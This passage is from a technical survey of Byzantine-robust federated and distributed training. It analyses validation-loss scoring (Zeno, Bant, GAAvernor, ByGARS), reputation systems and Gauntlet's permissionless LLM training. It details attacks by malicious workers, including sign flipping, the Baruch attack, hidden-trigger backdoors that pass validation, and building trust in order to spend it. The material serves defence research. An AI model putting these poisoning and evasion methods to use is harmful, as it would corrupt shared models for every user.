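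The convergence theorem covers smooth non-convex losses and every β in [0, 1). Compared with plain SGD at the same step size, setting β = 0.9 makes the part of the bound that depends on the starting point a tenth as large, and the part that comes from noise and attacks 172 times as large. Plain SGD with a step ten times as long would reduce the first part equally but increase the second only tenfold. The theorem therefore proves convergence to within some error but does not explain why Nesterov momentum should be faster. The bound is better for Nesterov momentum than for ordinary momentum at the server, where the factor is 190 instead of 172.

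In the experiments, 40 workers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with Krum as the robust rule. When 30 per cent of the workers sent the honest average with its sign reversed, Nesterov momentum reached 52 per cent accuracy after about 2,340 rounds and worker momentum after about 3,600. Plain SGD and ordinary server momentum did not reach that accuracy within 6,000 rounds. But the tests left out the Baruch attack, and their version of the Xie attack sent minus ten times the honest average, which is not a small shift. The results therefore provide little information about the hidden, repeated errors that worker momentum is meant to expose.

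### Muon, and how much averaging is best

The Muon optimiser replaces the update for each matrix of parameters with an orthogonal matrix, which has equal strength in every direction it acts on. This fixes the step size, so attackers can change a step's direction but not its length. In the Byzantine-robust version, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, and the server combines these averages with a robust rule before orthogonalising the result.

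Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the average gradient falls to a limited error, even if honest workers hold different data. As a decreases, the part of this error due to noise shrinks in proportion to √a, while the part due to old gradients grows roughly in proportion to 1/a. The part due to lasting differences between honest workers' data does not depend on a, because averaging over time cannot remove a difference that is present in every round.

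They tested several values of a by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. Five of the 25 workers were Byzantine and used an adaptive attack, and the honest workers had very different mixtures of classes. The noise and age columns below are calculated from the formulas above.

| Weight on newest gradient (a) | Noise remaining at a fixed model | Average age of gradients | Accuracy under attack |
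|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12% | 32 rounds | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 9 rounds | 74.0% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 2.3 rounds | 82.7% |
| 1 (no averaging) | 100% | 0 rounds | 73.4% |

Moderate averaging raised accuracy by nine points, but the strongest averaging lowered it by 22 points. The setting used in the main experiments, a = 0.1, barely improved on no averaging. In a run of only 500 rounds, gradients that are 32 rounds old on average may poorly reflect the current model. The best value is probably smaller in a longer run with smaller steps, as the theory suggests, but this experiment did not test that.

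Under the adaptive attack, Muon scored 74.0 per cent, while the next best method, which uses only the sign of each entry, scored 41.3. Muon's lead was about as large without any attack, when the scores were 88.0 and 54.3. To separate robustness from faster learning, Malinovsky and colleagues also started Muon and a simpler method, which only rescales each update to a fixed length, from the same trained model. Over 200 further rounds under a sign-flipping attack, Muon lost 1.9 percentage points less accuracy than the simpler method. Under a second attack the difference was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

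They also trained a small language model on short stories with seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. Its perplexity per byte, a measure of prediction error where 1 is perfect, was 1.875 without an attack and 1.876 under sign flipping. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser, the figures were 2.268 and 2.315.

The robust rule mattered little in the original tests on mild attacks, where a plain mean of the workers' averages did at least as well as the geometric median in all twelve comparisons. It mattered more when attackers could try out four false messages on the current geometric median before choosing one. Accuracy then fell from 88.7 to 10.0 per cent with the plain mean. It fell from 88.1 to 36.5 per cent with the geometric median, even though only five of the 25 messages were false and every honest worker was using momentum.

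## Judging workers by whether their updates reduce the loss

Robust rules and running totals compare workers with one another, so they fail once attackers form a majority. A server with some validation data can instead test an update by applying it to a copy of the model and checking whether the loss on that data falls. A single honest worker may then be enough, but the server has to trust the validation data rather than the majority of workers.

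### Zeno: a new ranking every round

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give each update u the score

f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ|u|².

Here f_r is the loss on a small random batch of validation data, γ is the step size and ρ sets the penalty for long updates. The server drops the b̂ updates with the lowest scores, where b̂ is its guess at the number of Byzantine workers, and averages the rest.

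Suppose the loss is ½x², the model is at x = 2, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.005. The true gradient is 2, and three workers send these updates:

| Update | New x | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (honest) | 1.78 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| −2 (sign flipped) | 2.2 | −0.42 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| 38 (far too long) | −1.8 | 0.38 | 7.22 | −6.84 |

The update of 38 lowers the loss almost as much as the honest one because it carries the model past the minimum, so only the penalty distinguishes the two. With b̂ = 2 the server keeps just the honest update, but with b̂ = 1 it averages 2.2 and −2, and the model barely moves. Zeno keeps a fixed number of updates however badly they score, so b̂ must be at least as large as the true number of attackers.

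Xie and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers and scored updates on four images per round. When 12 workers sent the same reversed gradient, Zeno was the only rule they tested that did not diverge. Zeno did much worse in the SafeguardSGD tests, where ten images were too few to identify reversed gradients reliably.

Zeno's server discards the scores after every round, so different workers may be faulty each time. Wei and Liu nevertheless group Zeno with history-based methods.

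Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, extended the idea to anonymous workers that send gradients whenever they finish. The server cannot keep a record of such workers, and it has no batch of updates to rank. It therefore scales each gradient g to the length of its own validation gradient v and accepts it if

γ v·g − ρ|g|² ≥ −γε.

With the published settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1) and a validation gradient v of length 1, any gradient within about 95 degrees of v passes. A random vector often passes too, because in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to v, but the scaling limits the harm it can do.

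When eight of ten workers sent −10 times their gradient, the model still learned, although the server rejected about half of the honest gradients. Kardam, a rival method that does keep a record of how sharply each worker's gradients change, rejected nearly 99 per cent of the honest gradients. This is weak evidence against keeping records, because Kardam assumes that honest workers supply most of the gradients in any short sequence, which was not true in this test.

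### Why carry the scores forward?

A test on a few examples is noisy. Suppose an honest update lowers the loss by 1 unit per example on average, but the effect varies between examples with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are normally distributed, a test on ten examples wrongly shows the update raising the loss 38 per cent of the time. With 100 examples the figure is 16 per cent, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1 per cent.

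A server that tests a worker on ten new examples in each of 100 rounds uses 1,000 examples in all. If the worker's behaviour stays the same, its average score is as reliable as one test on 1,000 examples. The examples must be new each time because any peculiarity in a reused set of ten would affect every round, and averaging could not remove it.

### GAAvernor: learning how much credit to give

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian’s GAAvernor*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to set the workers' weights. The server holds a "quasi-validation set", usually of fewer than ten examples, which may come from a somewhat different source than the training data. The method has five parts:

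1. The *state* consists of the workers' current gradients, the model's parameters and the loss on the quasi-validation set.
2. The *action* is a list of m credits, one per worker. They are never negative and add up to one, so they form a point on a simplex. Each worker starts with 1/m.
3. The server multiplies each gradient by its worker's credit, adds up the results and moves the model in the opposite direction.
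4. The *reward* is the resulting fall in the loss on the quasi-validation set.
5. The *policy* is a small recurrent neural network that computes new credits from the new state and the previous credits. After every five rounds, the server adjusts this network to increase the total reward, counting each round 0.9 times as much as the one before. The latest credits carry over into the next five rounds.

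The record therefore consists of the credits and whatever the policy network has learned. The network ends in a softmax, which makes every credit positive, so even a worker with a credit of 0.001 could do damage by sending a long enough vector. The network receives the gradients before it sets the credits and can respond to such a vector, but the algorithm does not limit a gradient's length.

Pan and colleagues assume that the server is secure, that honest workers draw from the same distribution and that attackers never compromise one particular worker. They suggest that the server can guarantee this last condition by simulating a worker itself, but it would need training data, which a federated server may not have.

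For convex losses, they prove that the excess loss falls to at most

√2 · F · √KL,

where F is the largest possible loss and KL measures how far the quasi-validation distribution is from the training distribution. In their healthcare test they put KL at 0.16 and F at 0.23, which gives a lasting error of 0.13. That value of F is too low. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes already has a loss of 2.3, and using 2.3 raises the lasting error to 1.3. The bound shows that a mismatch in the data matters, but it guarantees little in this case.

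### GAAvernor under attack

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, Yelp restaurant reviews and US healthcare records, with ten workers for Yelp and 50 for the others. With half the workers Byzantine on Yelp, GAAvernor reached over 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.5 per cent without an attack. Krum and the geometric median did no better than guessing. GAAvernor also worked when 70 per cent of the workers were Byzantine.

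In other tests, the attackers varied their behaviour to make their record misleading. On MNIST they controlled 49 of the 50 workers, and each one could switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour every five rounds. Accuracy averaged about 90 per cent, against 96.4 per cent without an attack. When 70 per cent of workers behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds and then attacked together, accuracy did not visibly drop. Pan and colleagues also report good results in some cases when 90 per cent of workers were Byzantine. In one run, nine of ten workers began Byzantine and all ten swapped roles every 1,000 rounds, so the Byzantine share alternated between 90 and 10 per cent. The credits roughly followed these swaps.

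But most of these attacks were crude. Each Byzantine worker sent a vector with almost exactly 0.5 in every entry. In the healthcare test, such a vector has a length of about 91, compared with an average of 0.36 for honest gradients. We can therefore learn little from these results about small, hidden shifts like those of Baruch and colleagues.

The server can also use the credits to identify attackers, by flagging the workers with the least credit. Pan and colleagues compared this with flagging the workers whose gradients were farthest from those of the others. The table shows what share of the flagged workers were Byzantine in the MNIST experiments.

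| Byzantine workers | Workers flagged | Lowest credit | Farthest from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 | 15 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 35 of 50 | 10 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 35 of 50 | 35 | 99.9% | 57.1% |

The 57.1 per cent figure is 20 out of 35. When most workers were attackers, the distance method flagged all 15 honest workers before any Byzantine ones.

In a more targeted attack, the attackers knew the pool of 1,000 examples from which the server had drawn its data, but not which few it had drawn. They sent gradients designed to lower the loss on the pool while raising it on their own training data, with ten times as much weight on the second goal. Combined with an attempt to distort the record, this attack left accuracy at about 82 per cent on Yelp and 65 per cent on healthcare, where it was 73.1 per cent without an attack. The test was fairly weak, because if the pool and the training data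 give similar gradients g, the message is roughly g − 10g = −9g, an ordinary reversed gradient. Pan and colleagues concede that attackers who knew the exact examples could win the server's full trust.

GAAvernor also had one unstable run on MNIST, in which the credits kept fluctuating. False gradients there changed the loss about as much as honest ones did, so the policy could learn little from the reward.

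### ByGARS: reputations below zero

In GAAvernor, the worst a worker can receive is almost no credit. Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, let reputation scores go negative, so that the server can make use of a worker that reliably sends the wrong direction. In the faster version, ByGARS++, the server computes a validation gradient v each round and updates worker i's reputation q_i from its gradient g_i:

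q_i ← (1 − a)q_i + a(g_i · v).

It moves the model against the sum of all q_i g_i. An honest gradient usually points in roughly the same direction as v, so the worker gets a positive reputation. A worker that flips its gradient's sign gets a negative reputation, and multiplying the gradient by this reputation restores its original direction. A worker that sends a random vector gets a reputation close to zero, because the vector is nearly perpendicular to v. Training can therefore work even if every worker is Byzantine. The slower version, ByGARS, adjusts the reputations several times per round to find weights that would lower the validation loss.

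The convergence proof covers strongly convex losses and attackers that multiply their honest gradients by random numbers from a distribution that stays the same throughout training. Regatti and colleagues also tested a mixed group of seven attackers and one honest worker on CIFAR-10, and reported that the methods withstood it.

An attacker that changes its behaviour can exploit how slowly its reputation changes. Suppose a = 0.1 and a worker has flipped its gradients for long enough to reach a reputation of −1. If it then sends honest gradients, its reputation stays negative for seven rounds, during which the server moves the model the wrong way. ByGARS++ applies the old reputation to the new gradient before updating the reputation, so it does not check the current gradient before using it.

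### Bant: a record and a current test

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, combine a record with a test of the current gradient. The AAAI conference published the work in 2026 under the title *Bant*, which is also the name of the main algorithm. The server tries out each worker's gradient and measures how much the loss on its "trial" data falls. It divides these falls by their total to give each worker a share, counting any increase in the loss as zero. It then updates each worker's trust score:

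new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × current share.

Suppose four workers each have a score of 0.25 and a = 0.2. In one round, two gradients lower the trial loss by 0.3 and 0.1, while the other two raise it. The shares are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the new scores are 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The server applies only the two gradients that lowered the loss. An honest worker with one unlucky gradient loses little trust, and the server rejects a gradient that raises the trial loss even if it comes from a trusted worker.

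This current test lets the set of honest workers change from round to round, as long as at least one is honest each time. The server counts itself as a worker, which guarantees this. For convex losses, Molodtsov and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

(4m/(aG)) · Δ/(γT) + 6Lγσ² + 3δ₁ + 4ζ(N).

Here G is the smallest number of honest workers in any round, and Δ is how far the trial loss can fall. δ₁ measures lasting differences between honest workers' data, and ζ(N) is the error from using only N trial examples. More training reduces the first term and a smaller step size reduces the second, but neither reduces the last two.

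The theorem's bound is best at a = 1, when the server keeps no record. A smaller a gives the past more weight but makes the bound's first term larger. The theorem therefore does not show that the record helps. Molodtsov and colleagues justify the record by its steadier convergence in practice.

The proof needs convexity because the server tests each gradient separately but applies a combination. On a convex loss, a weighted average of steps that each lower the loss also lowers it. On a neural network, two gradients might lead towards different minima, and their average could land at a point of higher loss between them. A variant, AutoBant, avoids this problem by choosing the weighting of the gradients that most reduces the trial loss each round. It has a better bound that also covers non-convex losses, and it keeps no record of the workers.

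Molodtsov and colleagues tested these methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, with each hospital acting as one client. They used 100 recordings from a separate public collection as the trial data. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, where 1 is perfect. SimBant, another variant, compares each client's model outputs with the server's.

| Method | No attack | False labels, 60% Byzantine | Random gradients, 60% | Reversed average, 80% | Baruch attack, 40% |
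|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SafeguardSGD | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Bant did better than AutoBant in four of the five columns, despite its weaker guarantee. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the record, because the two methods also choose their weights differently. For example, AutoBant's approximate search tends to leave attackers with small positive weights.

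The comparison with SafeguardSGD and centred clipping is fair only in the last column, since both methods need an honest majority. Zeno does not need one, so its scores are more surprising. Molodtsov and colleagues point to its reliance on a known number of attackers. With only five hospitals, one wrongly accepted client makes a large difference.

### Gauntlet: rating paid strangers

Since 2025, developers have used a loss-based record to train language models with participants they do not know. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system on the Bittensor blockchain that anyone can join. Participants, called peers, earn tokens for useful updates. A validator does the server's job of judging the peers.

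In each round, the validator picks a few peers at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on random training data. These loss reductions vary too much between rounds to compare directly, but the ranking within a round is more consistent. The validator therefore treats each round as a match between the selected peers and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for games with many players. A peer's rating can build up even if the validator tests it only occasionally.

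A peer could earn a good rating by copying someone else's update. To prevent this, the validator assigns each peer its own data and checks whether the peer's update reduces the loss more on those data than on random data. It records +1 if so and −1 if not, and keeps a running average of these values. A peer that ignores its assigned data should average about zero. The final score is the rating multiplied by this average, so a copier scores close to zero even with a high rating.

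The validator also makes quick checks on a larger group of peers. If a peer's update is late, missing or badly formatted, or if its model has drifted too far from the shared one, the validator multiplies the peer's running average by 0.75, so four failures in a row reduce it to 32 per cent of its former value. The 15 peers with the highest scores contribute equally to the model. Payment depends on the square of a peer's lead over the lowest score, which discourages people from splitting their computers among many weak identities.

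The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, with the validator testing five peers per round. The model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2 per cent on three standard benchmarks. A model that Lidin and colleagues trained centrally for the same number of steps scored 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report a later and much larger run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At least 70 peers took part over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and Gauntlet used the updates of 16.9. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the new model scored 80.6 per cent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3.

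These runs show that loss-based ratings can work on a large scale with unvetted participants, but not how well Gauntlet resists a determined attacker, because nobody knows how many peers tried to do harm. The controlled simulations in the 2025 paper included a peer with twice the usual data and one that had fallen three steps behind, but none that tried to sabotage the training. Payment gives most peers a reason to be useful, but someone who wants to ruin the model may not care about losing tokens.

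Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour and that one bad update can enter the model before a peer's score falls. To limit the damage, the first run scaled all updates to the same length, and the larger run scaled them relative to the median length.

### How much data does the server need?

Xie and colleagues concluded from their theorem that Zeno could score updates on a single example without slowing convergence. Molodtsov and colleagues found an error in the proof. The proof treats the validation loss as an unbiased estimate of the true loss at the new model, but the server used the same validation batch to choose that model.

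Picking the update that looks best on a trial batch tends to overstate the improvement. Suppose two updates have no real effect, but noise independently makes each appear to change the loss by +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the server picks the one that looks better, the apparent improvement averages 0.5, although the true improvement is zero. A larger batch reduces this bias. In the bound for Bant, the corresponding error ζ(N) falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so increasing the trial batch from 100 to 500 examples cuts this error to about a fifth.

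Even so, judging an update can take far less data than training a model. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, while an honest worker's gradient and the validation gradient each contain independent noise of length 10, spread evenly over 270,000 parameters. The validation gradient would be a poor update, since its noise is ten times as long as its signal. But the two noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so their inner product is typically about 100/√270,000 = 0.19. The true gradient contributes 1 to the inner product of the two gradients, so the server would almost always recognise the honest gradient.

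Real noise is usually concentrated in fewer directions, which makes the test less reliable. The Zeno++ experiments are consistent with this. Training on the server's 2,500 images alone worked badly, but batches of 128 of those images were good enough to filter the workers' gradients, although the filter also rejected half the honest ones. GAAvernor reached similar final accuracy on Yelp with one validation example as with 1,000, though training was slower and more variable. Yelp has only two classes, and the false gradients in these tests were easy to spot, so one example would probably not be enough for harder tasks.

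### When the server's data differ from the clients'

More examples do not help if they come from the wrong source. Suppose the clients' average loss is ½x², with its minimum at 0, but the loss on the server's data is ½(x − 0.5)². Starting from x = 2, honest gradients lower both losses until the model reaches 0.5. After that they raise the server's loss, so a server that accepts only updates that reduce its own loss rejects them. The model stops at 0.5, where the clients' loss is 0.125 above its minimum. Keeping a record of past behaviour makes this worse, because honest clients then lose credit in every round, while an attacker that pushes the model back towards 0.5 gains it.

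The convergence bound for Zeno++ includes a term for this mismatch, which remains under any settings that let some gradients pass the test. Xie and colleagues state that the whole bound falls to zero if the step size is small enough. But their theorem also requires a penalty ρ that shrinks more slowly than the step size, and with very small steps no gradient could pass.

Suitable data can also be hard to obtain. Regatti and colleagues suggest using public datasets, data that workers volunteer or even data from old leaks. Molodtsov and colleagues object that letting the server hold a representative sample of every client's data undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Their own method needs less, but still assumes that the server's data resemble the clients'. The heart-recording test suggests that public data can sometimes be close enough. A server without suitable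 data can still keep reputation scores, but must base them on the clients' behaviour alone.

### Harm that the validation loss misses

An update can lower the validation loss and still be malicious. Suppose the earlier example has a second parameter, y, that affects only how the model treats images with a certain hidden pattern. If the server's data contain no such images, the validation loss is still ½x². An attacker sends 2.2 for x, as an honest worker would, and −5 for y. This lowers the validation loss by exactly as much as the honest update does. Zeno's length penalty lowers the score from 0.39 to 0.27, but Bant gives both workers the same share, and ByGARS++ gives them the same reputation.

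Keeping a record does not expose this attacker, because its updates help by the server's measure and so earn it credit in every round. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that GAAvernor may be weak against attacks on particular examples. They tested quasi-validation sets with some classes missing, and on healthcare the model still reached about 75 per cent accuracy with five of the ten classes absent. But that is accuracy over all classes, which can hide targeted damage, as it did with Baruch and colleagues' backdoor.

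The server can add validation examples for harms it expects, such as images with a known trigger pattern, but not for a trigger that only the attacker knows.

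## Reputation as an estimated probability of good behaviour

A server can also judge each client's update as good or bad in every round and count the verdicts. It can then use a client's counts to estimate how likely that client's next update is to be good. The verdict may come from validation loss, a comparison with other clients or a prediction based on the client's past, and the counting works the same way in each case.

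### Counting good and bad rounds

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, devised the standard method for online marketplaces. A party with r good transactions and s bad ones has the score

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

This is the same as starting everyone with one imaginary good transaction and one bad one, or prior counts of (1, 1). A newcomer scores 0.5, and a party with seven good transactions and one bad one scores 8/10 = 0.8. The score is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each probability of good behaviour is, given the counts. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. A client with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has the same score as a newcomer, but its score is much less uncertain.

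As ElSalamouny (2009) explains, the model assumes that each party's probability of behaving well never changes. An attacker can break this assumption. Suppose a client behaves well for 50 rounds and then sends only bad updates, all of which the server recognises. The client's counts are (51, 1) after the good rounds, and then only the second number grows. The score falls below one half after 51 bad rounds.

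Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to discount old evidence. Before adding a new verdict, the server multiplies the existing counts by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.95, a verdict from 20 rounds ago has 36 per cent of its original weight, and the counts never total more than about 20 rounds' worth of evidence. After 50 good rounds, the good count is 18.5 instead of 51, and 13 bad rounds are then enough to bring the score below one half.

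Discounting helps a past offender just as much. After 50 bad rounds, a client needs 51 good ones to bring its score back above one half without discounting, but only 13 with it. An attacker can use this to attack repeatedly. If the client in the example stops attacking after 12 bad rounds, it still scores 0.52, and 30 good rounds bring it back to 0.9. Without discounting, that recovery would take 66 good rounds.

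### Earning trust in order to spend it

Attackers were building up reputations to exploit them before federated learning existed. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

In federated learning, the value of such preparation depends on how the server uses the score. If the server multiplies each update by the client's current score, without discounting, the client in the example has as much influence over the 500 rounds after it turns bad as it would in about 121 rounds at full weight. With a discount of 0.95, this falls to about 19 rounds. Discounting also limits the benefit of longer preparation. After 1,000 good rounds, an attacker's remaining influence equals about 20 rounds at full weight,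 whereas without discounting its score would stay at or above one half for another 1,000 bad rounds.

A server that tests every update and discards those that fail is much less exposed. It may invite an attacker with a good reputation to more rounds, but the attacker's updates still have to pass the test.

### Blocking clients and inviting them

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* presents Adaptive Federated Averaging, which discards updates that lie far from the rest, on the assumption that honest updates resemble one another. It estimates each client's quality with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations. Once a client has sent enough bad updates, the server bars it from later rounds. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023) object in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the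 method judges clients on their overall record, so an attacker can earn trust early and keep being selected after it starts misbehaving.

When a server estimates reputation with a beta distribution, a client's early record could greatly affect how soon the server blocks it. Suppose the server blocks a client once it is 95 per cent sure that the client's probability of good behaviour is below one half. A newcomer reaches that point after four bad rounds in a row, but a client with 50 good rounds reaches it only after about 68 bad ones. The rule can also block honest newcomers. If the test wrongly flags a quarter of honest updates, one honest newcomer in 256 fails its first four tests and is permanently blocked.

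*Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses the counts to decide which workers to invite. Its method, MAB-RFL, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler should mostly play the machines that have paid well, but must sometimes try the others. In Thompson sampling, a standard solution, the gambler draws a random number from each machine's beta distribution and plays the machine with the highest number.

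A federated server needs many clients in each round and does not know how many are honest. MAB-RFL therefore draws a probability p from each client's beta distribution and invites that client with probability p. A client's overall chance of an invitation equals its score, so the server could skip the draw and use the score as the probability. Wan and colleagues argue that the draw gives rarely tested clients a better chance, because their wide distributions sometimes produce a large p, but those distributions also produce small values, and the two effects cancel exactly. Rarely tested clients still get invitations because their scores are close to one half.

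The verdicts come from two tests:

1. The server looks for updates that point in nearly the same direction. It links any two whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and rejects the largest linked group. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) On CIFAR-10 the threshold starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.1 by round 23. It can be this low because honest updates become almost perpendicular to one another as training converges.
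2. The server combines each remaining update with a little of that client's previous ones, reduces the results to their main features and splits them into two clusters. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, it rejects the smaller one.

A rejected client's bad count goes up by one, and every other participant's good count goes up by one. MAB-RFL never discounts either count.

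The first test lets attackers damage an honest client's reputation. If they can see its update and send copies of it, the server links the honest client to the copies and may reject them all. In one of Wan and colleagues' own experiments, half of the attackers copied an honest update, which diverted the test from the other half and removed one honest client from the round.

When 48 per cent of 50 clients used the Baruch attack, MAB-RFL reached 73.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next best method, an outlier filter called DnC, reached 40.6 per cent. With 30 per cent attackers, MAB-RFL reached 74.8 per cent and DnC 74.1. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of using clients' past behaviour, because the methods also test updates differently.

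In a smaller experiment, 15 of 50 clients were malicious, and the server selected ten per round. When it selected at random and then discarded every malicious update, final accuracy was about 5 per cent lower than when it selected ten honest clients. Random selection left an average of only seven useful updates per round. The experiment assumed that the server knew exactly which clients were malicious, so this difference in accuracy is the most that a perfect record of past behaviour could contribute.

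### Adding recent conduct to the overall record

The four-pronged defence keeps two sets of counts for each client, one for its whole history and one for the last ten rounds in which the server selected it. The server uses whichever set has the lower share of good rounds, or the recent set if the shares are equal. A client therefore needs both a good history and good recent conduct to receive regular invitations.

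This makes trust quick to lose and slow to regain. The table applies each method to the earlier example, with prior counts of (1, 1) and a client that takes part in every round.

| Record | Bad rounds until a client with 50 good ones falls below 0.5 | Good rounds until a client with 50 bad ones rises above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51 | 51 |
| Full history, discounted by 0.95 | 13 | 13 |
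| Worse of full history and last ten rounds | 6 | 51 |

In practice recovery takes even longer, because the server rarely invites a client with a low score. After 50 bad rounds both shares are zero, so the server uses the recent counts. These give the client a score of 1/12 and an average wait of 12 rounds for its next invitation. After one good verdict, the full history becomes the worse of the two records, so the score falls to 2/53 and the average wait more than doubles. Collecting 51 good verdicts would take about 240 rounds. An honest client that has failed a faulty test many times faces the same wait.

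The server avoids some early mistakes by inviting every worker for the first ten rounds. But an attacker that behaves well during those rounds starts the selective phase with a score of 11/12.

Reputation-based selection is one of the defence's four parts. The server also rejects updates that are nearly identical, removes outliers and uses a neural network to clean up suspicious updates that remain. Wan and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with each part removed in turn and 30 per cent of clients malicious. Without reputation-based selection, accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 3.4 percentage points, depending on the attack. Removing the similarity test lowered accuracy by 4.9 points under the Baruch attack, and removing the outlier test lowered it by 10.5 points when attackers trained on false labels. Most of the protection therefore came from the tests on individual updates. None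 of the attackers behaved well at first and badly later, so the experiments did not measure the benefit of tracking recent conduct.

### FLARE: three scores and a moving threshold

FLARE, which Younesi and colleagues published in November 2025, replaces the single verdict with three scores:

- *Consistency* is a running average of the cosine similarity between a client's update and its own past updates. The newest value has a weight of 0.3.
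- *Anomaly* depends on the update's distance d from the round's mean, with each parameter scaled by its variability. The score is 1 if d is at most 2.5, and exp(−0.5(d − 2.5)) otherwise. A distance of 5 gives 0.29.
- *Temporal behaviour* is 0.7 times the client's participation rate plus 0.3/(1 + the variance of its response times).

The server combines them into a reputation R, using weights that it adjusts during training. It then compares R with the threshold

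Θ = 0.5 + 0.4 × (convergence) − 0.5 × (share of suspicious updates).

A client has full weight if its reputation R is at least Θ, weight R/Θ if R is between Θ/2 and Θ, and no weight if R is below Θ/2. After each round, R rises by 0.05 if the client's behaviour was acceptable and falls by 0.15 if it was not.

With these step sizes, a client's reputation has no net change if the server catches it misbehaving in one round out of four, because three increases of 0.05 cancel one decrease of 0.15. The "adaptive" attackers in the experiments misbehaved slightly more often, 30 per cent of the time. An attacker that misbehaved in one round out of five would always recover fully before its next attack. The steps may matter less than this suggests, because in the published algorithm the server recalculates R from the three scores whenever a client takes part, overwriting the stepped value.

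The threshold also falls when many updates look suspicious. Younesi and colleagues intend this to prevent the server from excluding too many clients during an attack, but colluding attackers could exploit it. If a fifth of the clients send obviously bad updates, Θ drops by 0.1, which makes it easier for colluding clients that send subtler ones to keep their weight.

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 200 rounds. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 87.0 and 89.4 per cent under false labels, random noise, scaled gradients and the adaptive attack. Under the Baruch attack, it was 29.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 22.6 per cent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The same figures appear elsewhere in the paper as scores for detecting attackers, so it is unclear whether they measure accuracy or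 detection. The losses still show that training failed under the Baruch attack. On CIFAR-10 the loss was 3.8, compared with 1.5 without an attack and 2.3 for a model that gives all ten classes equal probability.

The consistency score may help such an attacker, because it compares a client only with its own past. A client that pushes the model in the same wrong direction every round looks consistent. The Baruch attack also stays within the normal scatter of honest updates, which keeps its anomaly score high. An attacker can get a good temporal score by joining every round and answering promptly.

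### OpenCLAW-Nexus: discounted counts without a central server

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (May 2026) uses discounted beta counts in a network with no central server. After each round, at least three other participants test whether a participant's update improves accuracy on different parts of a public set of 5,000 images. A majority vote decides the verdict. Each participant starts with counts of (1, 1), and λ is 0.95. The resulting score affects whether the participant is chosen for training, how much weight its update has, and how much its vote counts when the network decides whether to accept a new model.

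The paper proves how far apart the scores of honest and Byzantine participants should be. Suppose honest participants pass the test with probability p_h and Byzantine ones with probability p_b. After T rounds, the expected gap between their scores is

(p_h − p_b) × S/(2λ^T + S), where S = 1 + λ + … + λ^(T−1).

The proof is short because the total of the two counts, 2λ^T + S, does not depend on the verdicts. For a participant that passes with probability p, the expected good count is λ^T + pS. Dividing this by the total gives the expected score, and subtracting one group's score from the other's gives the formula. With λ = 0.95, the gap reaches 87 per cent of its final size, p_h − p_b, after ten rounds and 99 per cent after 50. Reputation can therefore separate the two groups only as far as the test does.

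In a trial on 1,000 machines, 200 of which could train the model, a fifth of the participants were unreliable and failed 40 per cent of the time. After about 50 rounds, honest participants scored above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. Under the theorem, the score of a participant that succeeds 60 per cent of the time should settle near 0.6, so the verdicts may have been harsher than the description suggests.

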